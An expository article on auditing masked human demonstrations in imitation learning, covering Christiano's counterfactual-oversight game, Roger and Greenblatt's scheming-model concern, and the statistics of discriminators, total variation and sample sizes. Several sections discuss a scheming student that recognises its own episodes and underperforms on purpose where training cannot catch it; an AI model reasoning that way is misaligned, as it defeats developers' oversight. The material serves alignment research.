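# Auditing masked human demonstrations with discriminators of increasing strength

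## Why a model should not be able to tell human episodes from its own

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act much as people did in recorded demonstrations. A person carries out a task, and a record is kept of what they saw and did. Training then gradually adjusts the model to give more probability to the recorded actions in the recorded circumstances. The practice is common. As the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016), object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the system tries different actions and a numerical reward determines which of them the training strengthens.

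Imitation is appealing for safety because a system that does only what a careful person would do in its place will avoid most catastrophes, since most come from actions no careful person would take. But according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, so imitation serves only as a stepping stone, with imitators working as research assistants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise sees no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the people it copies. Proposals that rely on imitation therefore aim only for a large amount of roughly human-level work that people can trust without checking every piece.

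Each unit of data is an *episode*, one complete attempt at a task, consisting of the prompt, the actions or text that followed, and any results from tools. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the episode contains the request, each command and its output, and the repaired code. An episode is a *human episode* if a person produced the actions and a *model episode* if an AI model did. The *student* is the model that learns from the human episodes, and some proposals need it to be unable to tell the two kinds apart. This takes work, because people and models tend to leave different traces. *Masking* means changing episodes so that nobody can tell their source from style, format, timing or other traces.

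### A person consulted once in a hundred thousand times

Human time is expensive and people answer slowly, so a system that acts only on a person's instructions loses much of the speed that makes it useful. Christiano's essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, preserved on the website Arbital, proposes an alternative called human-in-the-counterfactual-loop. Whenever the system needs guidance, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, 0.001% in the essay's example. The system consults a person only if the coin comes up heads. That person gets the relevant context and may answer long after the decision. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads and acts on that prediction.

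At that rate there is one real consultation for every hundred thousand decisions. These consultations are still needed because they give the predictor a concrete event to predict. A weak predictor also needs the answers as training data, and an overseer who is almost never consulted will forget how to do the job. The scheme doesn't fix bad predictions, but with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that the human overseer would also have made.

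All of this depends on the system being unable to predict how the coin will land. "What would the person say?" is then an ordinary conditional prediction of the sort that any useful predictor has to make. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies this to training. If people label a random subset of cases, drawn only after the system has made its decision, then the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the others, and a system that behaves well on the labelled cases has to behave well on the rest. Christiano thought that a cryptographic random number generator would be overkill in practice, but he wanted the extreme version as a reference point, to check that a robust solution exists at all.

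The guarantee fits single decisions better than long episodes. When the system commits itself before the draw, nothing it has seen depends on the outcome. But a student that imitates whole episodes has thirty-nine earlier actions in view by its fortieth, and these came from a person if the episode is human and from the student if it is not. Those actions can reveal the result of the draw even if the draw itself stays secret. A mask has to stop this leak, which matters more when the *base rate*, the share of human episodes among all the episodes the student meets, is small, because nearly all of the student's work then happens where no human data corrects it.

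### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano doubted that making the student a good enough copy would avoid the leak. Arbital's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who stacks blocks, succeeding in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and letting the pile collapse in the rest. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. When it fails, its failures look just like the person's. Anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the human data contains no slow successes, while one trial in twenty is a collapse. By many natural measures of closeness, the best copy is therefore a robot that fails every time.

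Christiano's solution was to have the human imitate the machine too. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game between Hugh, a human overseer, Arthur, an AI system that imitates him, and Eva, a second AI system that evaluates their results. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Hugh must always accomplish the task, and within that limit he tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and simply tries to pass for Hugh. The design extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot tell from real data. Christiano adds a human who supplies the real data and tries to make it resemble the generated samples.

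The game continues until Eva cannot tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Hugh cannot do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh. Suppose Arthur never learns to do X. Hugh always does X, and Eva can by assumption recognise success, so she can separate them. Her classifier then divides the ways of achieving X into a set H that she attributes to Hugh and a set A that she attributes to Arthur. Arthur can find nothing that works in H, and Hugh can find nothing that works in A. If Eva can learn no such division, Christiano says that the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can achieve X. The intersection may be much weaker than either of them; for example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it cannot move at all.

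Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the game with an imitation algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, and describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner that chases stars to satisfy her can end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. To prevent this, Hugh can find out what Eva's rule is, stop collecting stars, and let her train again. He repeats this for each new rule she finds, so the demonstrator does the masking himself, one trace at a time. This only works if Hugh can understand Eva's rules, either by trial and error or because she can explain them. It gets harder when the person and the machine take quite different routes through the game. For such cases, Christiano suggests giving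 Hugh an AI assistant, such as an avatar that follows instructions like "move to point X", so that Hugh still makes the decisions but the movements look like a machine's.

The biased coin decides when the game is played. Most of the time the system takes Arthur's action. Occasionally it pauses, and Hugh, who has not seen that action, produces one that he would be content with and that might pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1, and if she is wrong, the scores are reversed.

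Christiano defines the intersection "relative to Eva". If Hugh fools a weak Eva, that shows only that she could not find the difference between his episodes and Arthur's. A stronger Eva might find it at once, and so might Arthur, who sees the same episodes.

### The requirement as Roger and Greenblatt stated it

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* (Roger, 2024) presents ideas from Ryan Greenblatt that make this an explicit condition. In this literature, a *scheming* AI pursues its own aims and behaves well only as long as that serves them. Roger and Greenblatt ask what useful work one could get from such an AI by training it to imitate people.

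Human demonstrations look promising for tasks with short answers. In one example, an AI faces a billion classification tasks, each answered with a single token (a word or a piece of one). People label 1% of them, and the AI trains on those labels and does the other 99%. Any intentional failure on a labelled task counts as an error, so training soon removes the tendency to fail on purpose. Roger estimates that at most a few such failures would occur on the labelled tasks, and therefore at most a few hundred across the whole billion, because the AI cannot tell which tasks are labelled. This works even if nobody can recognise a bad answer, as long as the human labellers do not give bad answers themselves.

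Longer outputs bring back the leak. Imitation gives assurance on the episodes that people produced, because there the training corrects every departure from what the person did. The assurance extends to the rest only while the model cannot tell the difference, and it lapses if the model can recognise its own output. The post states seven assumptions behind this:

- The AIs are at about human level or above.
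- They are scheming, and they know how their developers train and deploy them. (Developers may well be unsure of this; the post assumes the worst.)
- The developers want productive work from them, such as safety research.
- Training tasks and deployment tasks are indistinguishable, for example because the developers drew the first at random from the second.
- Training works. The post sets aside models that steer their own training and architectures that need far too many examples.
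- No AI can cause a catastrophe in just a few actions.
- Even when they try their best, the AIs cannot predict exactly how probable each human action is.

The fourth and the last assumptions matter most for masking. Random sampling makes the tasks alike, but not necessarily the attempts. The attempts differ because, under the last assumption, the student does not predict human actions perfectly. If it did, there would be nothing to mask.

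A reader of the post objected that it describes a known weakness of imitation learning, in which a copy's small errors lead it into situations the training data never covered, where it does even worse. Roger accepted the point and added it to the post. According to a reply in the same discussion, the danger comes from a model that is scheming and can also tell it has left the training data; either one alone would not be catastrophic in this setting. The post's remedy is to train the model on human continuations of model-written beginnings, in chunks short enough that classifiers cannot confidently tell the source, so masking is one way among others to meet the requirement. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) gives the general condition some experimental support, since training away deliberate underperformance worked there only when the models could not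 tell training from deployment.

### The case that imitators are safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that fears about advanced imitators are mostly mistaken. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they reason, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from any person. Training on human behaviour aims at "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider a safe target. In their view, anyone who claims that training will miss it so badly should carefully explain every step.

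Cohen and Hutter then answer six such accounts. The one closest to Roger and Greenblatt's worry is deceptive alignment, in which some part of the network has its own goals and imitates well during training so that it can act on them later. They reply first that this part would need to believe in a lasting world where deployment follows training, and that this belief does not follow from anything an imitation learner must understand to predict people. Second, they argue that training updates should gradually remove the part, because its only useful job during training is to let through the output of whatever does the imitating, which a constant could do equally well. They admit that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the architecture and is complicated by reusing the same weights in several places.

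In one way, Cohen and Hutter's argument needs very little indistinguishability. Taking over the world is a gross departure from human behaviour, and an imitator whose commas identified it in every paragraph could still never come near it. In another way, the argument needs a lot, because training a student to imitate has to make it imitate well on its own episodes too. A student that behaved one way after human text and another way after its own could match the human data perfectly and still fail to imitate humans on its own episodes, where it matters. Cohen and Hutter would say that nothing in the training produces such a student.

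The two sides are partly discussing different systems, so both could be right. Cohen and Hutter consider a learner that has only ever learned to imitate. Roger and Greenblatt start from a model that is already scheming, for whatever reason, and ask what imitation training can still get out of it. Cohen and Hutter also limit their reassurance to imitators, and they consider reinforcement learning agents dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty holds close to an imitator, and finds that such a penalty can fail to keep behaviour in bounds. Their strongest formal result for imitation also concerns an unusual learner. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove that an event which would have been unlikely with the demonstrator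 in charge has a bounded probability under their imitator. But that imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and calls in the demonstrator with the probability left over, a step that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Their argument therefore doesn't remove the need for a mask when the student has been through reinforcement learning.

### What a mask has to cover

Wording is the obvious clue to an episode's source, including favourite phrases, spelling and the way a person explains a choice. Formatting is another, such as headings, bullet points, indentation and the layout of a code comment. Length can also reveal the source, even when every sentence looks right. Roger gives the example of a model trained on human-written functions of exactly 100 lines. The model may often miss that length when it writes, but it would easily see that a function is not 100 lines long.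 Recognising a feature is often easier than producing it, so a student can fail to copy a human trait and still notice that it is missing.

Timing includes the pauses in a person's typing and the gaps between tool calls. It matters only if it reaches the student, but it can do so indirectly, as when a recording drops the keystrokes but keeps a tool result that includes a timestamp. The last kind is the pattern of errors. The block-stacking robot differs from the person in speed and, if it ends up imitating failure, in how often it fails. In office work, a person might make typos while a model might invent file names. Error patterns are probably the hardest to mask, because removing an error from an episode can leave later steps that make no sense.

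One can mask human episodes as they are produced, as Hugh does, or afterwards, for instance by having a third model rewrite both human and model episodes. Either way, the masking must preserve the person's judgement about what to do, because that is what made the human episode worth having. Roger allows people to make their work more AI-like, even by including mistakes an AI would make, but only where they are confident that the change is harmless.

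An audit tests the mask by giving masked human episodes and model episodes, collected on the same kinds of task, to a series of *discriminators*. A discriminator is any procedure that takes an episode and returns a score for "human" against "model". The series runs from simple statistical classifiers to larger trained ones, then prompted language models, and finally the student itself. For each discriminator, the auditor measures *distinguishability*, how well it separates the two sources, and compares the result with a limit fixed beforehand. If the data fail, someone has to find the trace that reveals the source, repair the mask, and repeat the test with a held-out discriminator, one that played no part in designing or training the mask. Nobody seems to have published an audit of exactly this kind. The evidence on how one would turn out comes from related work on identifying who or what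 wrote a text, removing an attribute from data, and testing whether models recognise their own writing.

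## What a discriminator's score measures

Suppose an auditor mixes equal numbers of masked human episodes and model episodes, and a discriminator labels 55% of them correctly. To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to know how well the best possible discriminator would do on the same episodes. The best possible discriminator's accuracy depends only on how often each source produces each episode.

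### The best possible discriminator

P(x) is the probability that the human source, after masking, produces episode x, and Q(x) is the probability that the model produces it. The *likelihood ratio* P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more probable the episode is under the human source than under the model. The best possible discriminator computes this ratio and labels the episode human if it is above 1 and model if it is below 1. Nobody can compute the ratio exactly for real episodes, because nobody knows P, but the accuracy of this ideal discriminator is an upper limit for all others.

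Imagine a mask that removes every difference except how an episode ends:

| Ending | Human episodes | Model episodes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Bulleted summary | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| No summary | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

The best discriminator here labels an episode "model" if it ends in a bulleted summary and "human" otherwise. It correctly labels about 80% of the human episodes and 40% of the model episodes. The average of these two rates is its *balanced accuracy*, 60%.

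The general case works the same way. Let A be the set of episodes that a discriminator labels human. It is right about a share P(A) of the human episodes and a share 1 − Q(A) of the model episodes, so its balanced accuracy is 1/2 + [P(A) − Q(A)]/2. To make this as large as possible, A should contain every episode that is more probable under the human source and no others. The largest difference that any set can reach is the *total variation distance*, or TV. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no episode could come from both. In the example it is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Therefore

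best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

By Le Cam's lemma, the sum of a discriminator's two error rates cannot be lower than 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions it is trying to tell apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound for AI text and shows that the likelihood-ratio rule reaches it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses the same result to argue that detectors must fall to chance as AI text approaches human text. This is a problem for a teacher checking essays, but reducing discriminators to chance is the purpose of masking human demonstrations.

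### From accuracy to AUC

Most discriminators return a graded score, and their balanced accuracy depends on where the auditor puts the cutoff. The *AUC* (area under the curve) avoids this choice. It is the probability that the discriminator scores a random human episode as more human than a random model episode, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For each cutoff, the curve plots the share of human episodes that the discriminator labels human against the share of model episodes that it labels human.

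Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that holds for every discriminator:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At any cutoff the two shares differ by at most TV, because each cutoff is one way of choosing the set A. The curve therefore never rises more than TV above the diagonal, so it cannot enter a triangle in the upper-left corner of the unit square. Two of the triangle's sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. A TV of 0.1 caps the AUC at 0.595, a TV of 0.2 at 0.68, and a TV of 0.5 at 0.875.

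Sadasivan and colleagues also show that, for any distribution of human text that leaves some sequences unused, they can construct a model distribution and a discriminator that reach the bound. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that the likelihood-ratio discriminator reaches it for every pair of distributions, but their proof covers only a single cutoff. In the example above, ranking episodes by likelihood ratio gives an AUC of 0.61, below the bound of 0.68. For every pair, the best discriminator's AUC is at least 1/2 + TV/2, because its ROC curve passes through a point TV above the diagonal and never falls below the straight lines from that point to the ends of the diagonal. In the example, this minimum is 0.60.

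### A real discriminator gives only a lower bound

A real discriminator's balanced accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). The accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + TV/2, so TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 55% shows that TV is at least 0.10, but an accuracy of 50% shows only that TV is at least 0, which is always true.

In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose auditing synthetic data with discriminators and calculate how far the estimated distance falls below the true one. The shortfall is exactly twice the discriminator's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible discriminator. If a discriminator scores 50%, the two sources may be identical, or they may be fully separable by a discriminator that nobody has tried.

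Text from language models is a real case of the second kind. The models pick their words with a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short seed into a long run of random-looking numbers. The possible seeds allow far fewer texts than true randomness would, and a person would almost never write one of them. As Sadasivan and colleagues explain, the true TV between human and model text is therefore close to 1, yet no discriminator with a realistic amount of computing can exploit this without the seed. So the auditor cares less about TV itself than about the part of it that the student could use.

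A poor cutoff can also hide a difference. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) compared two samples of 10,000 points from distributions that were identical except for 1% contamination in one. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) did no better than chance (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the contaminated sample and 13 from the clean one (p = 0.0009). A mask that leaves a giveaway phrase in one human episode out of a hundred would produce similar results. An auditor should therefore try several cutoffs, but must either choose among them on separate data or correct for having tried several, as one of Michel and Näf's estimators does.

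An upper limit on TV is much harder to get. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) shows that the number of samples needed to tell identical distributions from ones at least a fixed distance apart grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of possible outcomes. A ten-token passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible forms, so the test would need around 10^31 samples. An auditor who accepts a small difference and only wants to rule out a larger one needs even more, of order n/log n according to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021).

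These figures apply when nothing is known about the distributions in advance, and assumptions make the problem easier. Tao and colleagues assume Gaussian data, for which a simple classifier approaches the best one as the sample grows. But even then, the estimate improves more slowly the closer the two distributions are, so a better mask is harder to measure. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between human web text and the output of GPT-2 models by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and looking only at the sequence of groups. The distance shrank as the models got larger. Merging words can hide differences but not create them, so apart from sampling error, this estimate is also a lower bound.

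### The classifier two-sample test

The auditor still has to check that an accuracy above 50% isn't luck. The standard method is the *classifier two-sample test*, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out in five steps. Applied to episodes, they are:

1. Collect equal numbers of masked human episodes and model episodes, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set that do not overlap.
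3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with what chance would give.

The test set has to be separate because a flexible classifier can memorise its training episodes and label them all correctly, even if the labels were random. If the two sources are identical, each guess on a new episode has a 1/2 chance of being correct. The accuracy on n test episodes then approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of an accuracy at least as high as the one observed.

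Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from a machine learning conference, using a small neural network. With 216 test examples, it distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every run. When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, it falsely detected a difference in only 0.2% of runs. Topic is surely much easier to spot than the source of a well-masked episode, so the test's low false alarm rate carries over to masked episodes better than its power does.

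Training a classifier can be an efficient way to test whether two sources differ, even when that is the only question. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) found that for two Gaussian distributions with the same known covariance, testing the held-out accuracy of a standard linear classifier has power of the best achievable order.

### How many episodes the test needs

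With 1,000 balanced test episodes, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test is one-sided, so only accuracies above 50% count as evidence that the sources differ. At the usual 5% level, the classifier must score above 52.6% for the auditor to conclude that they do. Their power formula implies that a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% would pass that threshold only about 35% of the time.

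The table gives the number of test episodes needed for 80% power, meaning the test detects the difference in four audits out of five. The two-sided version needs more episodes because it also counts accuracies below 50% as evidence.

| True accuracy | TV is at least | Test episodes, one-sided | Test episodes, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 150 | 190 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 620 | 780 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 3,900 | 4,900 |
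| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 | 19,600 |

Halving the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 50% quadruples the number of test episodes needed, and half of those have to come from people. If a human episode takes an hour, the 2,450 human episodes for the two-sided test at 52% would take one person more than a year of full-time work, not counting any episodes used to train the classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that training and testing compete for the same data. A larger training set allows a more accurate classifier but leaves fewer episodes for showing that its accuracy is better than chance.

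But with enough episodes, a test will find some difference between the sources, however trivial, because two samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution. Michel and Näf repeat this old observation by the statistician Jerome Friedman and suggest reporting a lower bound on TV that holds with a chosen confidence, which is more useful than reporting only that the sources differ. The bound is the sum of the accuracies on the two sources, minus 1, minus a margin for sampling error. If a discriminator is right about 55% of 500 human episodes and 55% of 500 model episodes, the estimate is 0.10 and the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.05. The auditor can then state that TV is at least about 0.05.

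### Evidence adds up over an episode

How worrying an accuracy of 52% is depends heavily on whether it applies to a whole episode or to a single paragraph. Suppose an episode consists of many chunks that are independent given the source. The episode's likelihood ratio is then the product of the chunks' likelihood ratios, so their logarithms add, and many pieces of weak evidence can combine into strong evidence.

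If a discriminator's scores for single chunks are normally distributed with the same variance for both sources, and the human mean is d standard deviations higher, then the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to d ≈ 0.18. Adding the scores of 100 independent chunks multiplies the difference between the means by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10, so d rises to about 1.8 and the AUC to about 0.90. With 10 chunks the AUC is 0.65, and with 400 it is 0.99.

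The same thing happens without normal distributions. *Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025), a paper on an unrelated detection problem, gives bounds that use the Bhattacharyya coefficient B, the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes x. B is 1 for identical sources and 0 for sources with no overlap. The two error rates of the best discriminator add up to between 1 − √(1 − B²) and B. For independent chunks, the coefficients of the individual chunks multiply to give the coefficient of the whole episode. In the example, B is about 0.996 for one chunk and 0.67 for 100, which puts the TV of the whole episode between 0.33 and 0.74. The exact TV is 0.63 for the episode and 0.07 for a single chunk.

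Chakraborty and colleagues replied to the pessimism of Sadasivan and colleagues that a small total variation distance (TV) makes it hard to classify one sample, but the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Their argument uses the event whose probability differs most between the two sources. If the human source produces it with probability p and the model with probability p + TV, a discriminator can count how often it happens in n samples and check whether the count is closer to pn or (p + TV)n. This takes on the order of 1/TV² samples.

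The paper presents this number as a requirement, but its proof shows only that this many samples are enough. For a TV of 0.1 per sample and a target AUC of 0.90, the formula gives about 300 samples. It also relies on the paper's claim that the AUC bound is always reached. Replacing that bound with the floor of 1/2 + TV/2 raises the number to about 460. If the scores are Gaussian, about 50 samples are enough.

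How fast evidence adds up depends on the kind of trace as well as on TV. For example, two masks might both leave a TV of 0.01 per chunk in episodes of 100 chunks. If the trace is a slight shift in a Gaussian score, the AUC for whole episodes is only 0.57. If it is a phrase that people use in 1% of chunks and the model never uses, 63% of the human episodes contain the phrase at least once, and the AUC is 0.82. Rare but conclusive traces are therefore much more dangerous in long episodes than their TV per chunk suggests.

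Experiments also show that length helps detection, though the exact numbers are hard to apply to other settings. Chakraborty and colleagues tested existing detectors on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, along with machine-written continuations, and the AUC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered the detectors' performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. This is probably their closest test to masking, though it disguised machine text and an audit deals with disguised human work. In another experiment, a simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two passages from the same source instead of one. Combining two independent Gaussian scores would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence may have contributed.

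### When the chunks depend on each other

Real chunks are not independent, and Sadasivan and colleagues object to Chakraborty and colleagues' result on this ground, since the sentences of a document are often correlated. They add that a detector may have no further samples, because a teacher cannot ask a student for several essays just to check one. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, discusses both results. The shortage of samples matters less for masked episodes, because a long episode contains many chunks from one source, but the objection about correlation still applies.

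Correlation usually slows the accumulation down. In the Gaussian example, the scores of any two chunks from the same source might have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because a difficult task makes the whole episode look unusual. If the discriminator simply adds the scores, 100 chunks are then equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and the AUC is 0.65 instead of 0.90. Adding more chunks hardly helps, because even an endless episode would be equivalent to no more than ten independent chunks. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 chunks are equivalent to about 50, and the AUC is 0.81.

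Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples. They divide a text into independent groups, such as passages on different topics, and let the samples within a group depend on each other with strength ρ. The number of samples needed for detection rises by terms that grow with ρ and group size. The text still becomes detectable eventually, but only because the number of groups keeps growing. An episode that stays on one problem throughout may contain few groups.

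Dependence between chunks can also distinguish the model from people. Suppose that half the people in the data write British spelling and half American, each consistently, while the model picks one or the other at random in every chunk. The TV for a single chunk is then 0. But a model episode of eight chunks will be consistent throughout only once in 128 cases, so the TV for the whole episode is above 0.99. A discriminator that receives one chunk at a time would score 50% however strong it was, and the auditor would pass the mask even though any student could tell the model's episodes from the human ones. The discriminator therefore has to receive at least as much of an episode as the student will.

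### What the student concludes from the evidence

So far the test has used equal numbers of human and model episodes. A student may meet them in very different proportions, and may have learned this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an episode is human equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and these odds can be converted to a probability.

If 1% of episodes are human, the prior odds that an episode is human are 1 to 99. An episode that is 100 times more probable under the human source raises those odds to 100 to 99, so the student should assign a probability of about 50% that it is human. In a balanced test, the same evidence would give about 99%. An episode that is 100 times more probable under the model lowers the odds to 1 to 9,900, or a probability of about 0.01%. At the 0.001% rate of Christiano's biased coin, a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of "human" would raise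 the probability to only 0.1%.

The likelihood ratio can be calculated from a discriminator's output. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the ratio equals the classifier's odds times a known constant, which is 1 when the training data are balanced. If a well-calibrated classifier gives an episode a 99% probability of being human in a balanced test, the likelihood ratio is 99. Where only 1% of episodes are human, the same episode has a 50% probability of being human.

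A low base rate makes it hard for a student to be sure that an episode is human, but Roger and Greenblatt worry about a scheming student that recognises its own episodes. At a base rate of 1%, the student can be 99% sure that an episode is its own before reading any of it. The remaining 1% still makes failing on purpose risky. If the student does so regardless of the evidence, one failure in a hundred will fall on a human episode, and training will correct it. If it fails only where the evidence favours "model" by 100 to 1, this happens about once in 10,000 failures.

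Evidence for "model" is therefore more dangerous than evidence for "human", but neither TV nor AUC distinguishes the two. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 20% of their episodes and the model never uses it. The phrase's absence lowers the probability of "human" only from 1% to 0.8%, so the student stays almost as unsure as before in all of its own episodes. Now suppose every human-written function is exactly 100 lines long, as in Roger's example, and the model writes functions of that length 80% of the time. In the other 20% of its episodes, the student can be certain that no person wrote the function. In both cases TV is 0.20 and the best AUC is 0.60.

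## How to set up a fair test

The formulas for accuracy and total variation distance (TV) hold for any two sets of episodes, whatever makes them differ. If the student did different tasks from the people, a discriminator could reach 99% accuracy from the topic alone, and the auditor would learn nothing about the mask.

Benchmarks for detecting AI-written text have had this problem. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examines ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. In one collection of abstracts, checking only for two spaces in a row distinguishes human from machine text with 99% accuracy, because the human abstracts kept the line breaks and spacing of their source files while the machine abstracts were unbroken blocks. A language model trained on such abstracts had a macro-F1 score of at least 0.995 on them,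 where 1 is perfect. On four collections without the formatting difference it scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Removing the formatting differences before training raised the average on those four to 0.652.

Cleaning the data can also create a trace. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports a stray retweet marker in 10.8% of AI-written disaster posts and in none of the human ones, because the cleaning deleted user names from the AI posts but left the marker. A placeholder for user names appears in about 43% of the human posts and 6% of the AI posts. That difference alone gives an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.817 for the benchmark's detector.

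In an audit, leftover artifacts that a discriminator can use are flaws in the mask if they also appear in the student's training data, because the student could use them just as easily. Artifacts that appear only in the auditor's copy are flaws in the test, whereas a detection benchmark would treat both kinds as faults in the data.

### The same tasks, tools and limits

The auditor should have people and the student attempt the same tasks, with the same instructions, files, tools and length limit. One program should record all the episodes in one format. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) similarly puts research ideas from four sources into one format to compare them. It converts every idea to a title, a motivation of 259–330 words and a method of 449–866 words, and deletes a type of note that only one source produces.

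*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) has the closest published data for computer work. It recorded 48 human and 64 agent episodes on the same 16 tasks, with three hired people and four agent set-ups for each task. The human episodes averaged 5,831 actions, or 981 after keystrokes and scrolls were merged, and the agent episodes averaged 34, partly because one agent action might type a whole file while a human action might type a short phrase. A discriminator could separate these episodes by counting actions. The people could also use any software they liked, whereas the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design work. But when Wang and colleagues described both kinds of episode as a series of larger steps, 83% of the steps matched. How finely the recorder divides an episode can therefore greatly affect how different the human and agent episodes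 look, and the student's training data must use the same division as the test.

Other datasets cover parts of what an audit needs:

- *OSWorld-Human* (2025) gives human step sequences for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-using agents, in the benchmark's own action format. But these are the minimal steps to success, so they lack the detours and mistakes of ordinary human work.
- In *ScaleCUA* (2025), human experts work through a single recording system, on applications running in isolated software containers. An auditor could run the student in the same containers.
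- He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, start from 312 human episodes and add alternative actions from the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may suit a test of single decisions, but it doesn't provide complete model episodes.

In larger collections, the human and agent recordings often cover different tasks. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines human recordings of 22,625 tasks with agent runs on 361 tasks from a different benchmark. That is reasonable for training a model to judge whether a task succeeded, but in an audit the discriminator could tell humans from agents just by recognising the task.

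### Why both sources go through the mask

A model that rewrites text leaves its own traces. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had several language models polish the same 2,000 abstracts, and classifiers could tell which of two models had polished an abstract with around 80–90% accuracy. If only the human episodes go through a rewriter, the words it tends to use will mark an episode as human. If both sources go through the same rewriter, both pick up those words, and a discriminator can separate them only by differences that survive from the originals.

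However, masking the model episodes makes the test fair only if the student will also see them masked. A student normally sees its own earlier actions exactly as it wrote them. Unless the system rewrites those actions during the episode, the auditor has to compare masked human episodes with unaltered model episodes, even though this makes the test harder to pass. The same applies when the demonstrators do the masking themselves, as in Christiano's game with Hugh and Arthur.

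### Style and substance

Style is how a person words and lays out an episode, and substance is what they decided to do, such as which file to open first. The mask should remove only the style, but the substance can also reveal the source.

Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, measured the information from style and content separately in anonymous peer reviews. They tried to link each review to the reviewer's own paper, among a median of 414 candidates. When an AI model rewrote the reviews in neutral academic English, the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information from content only fell from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The right paper was still among the top ten candidates for 49.7% of the reviews, compared with 63.4% before the rewriting and 5.3% by chance. These figures are for telling one person from another, so they don't show how well a discriminator would tell people from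 a model. But any rewriter that preserves meaning will probably also preserve the clues in the content.

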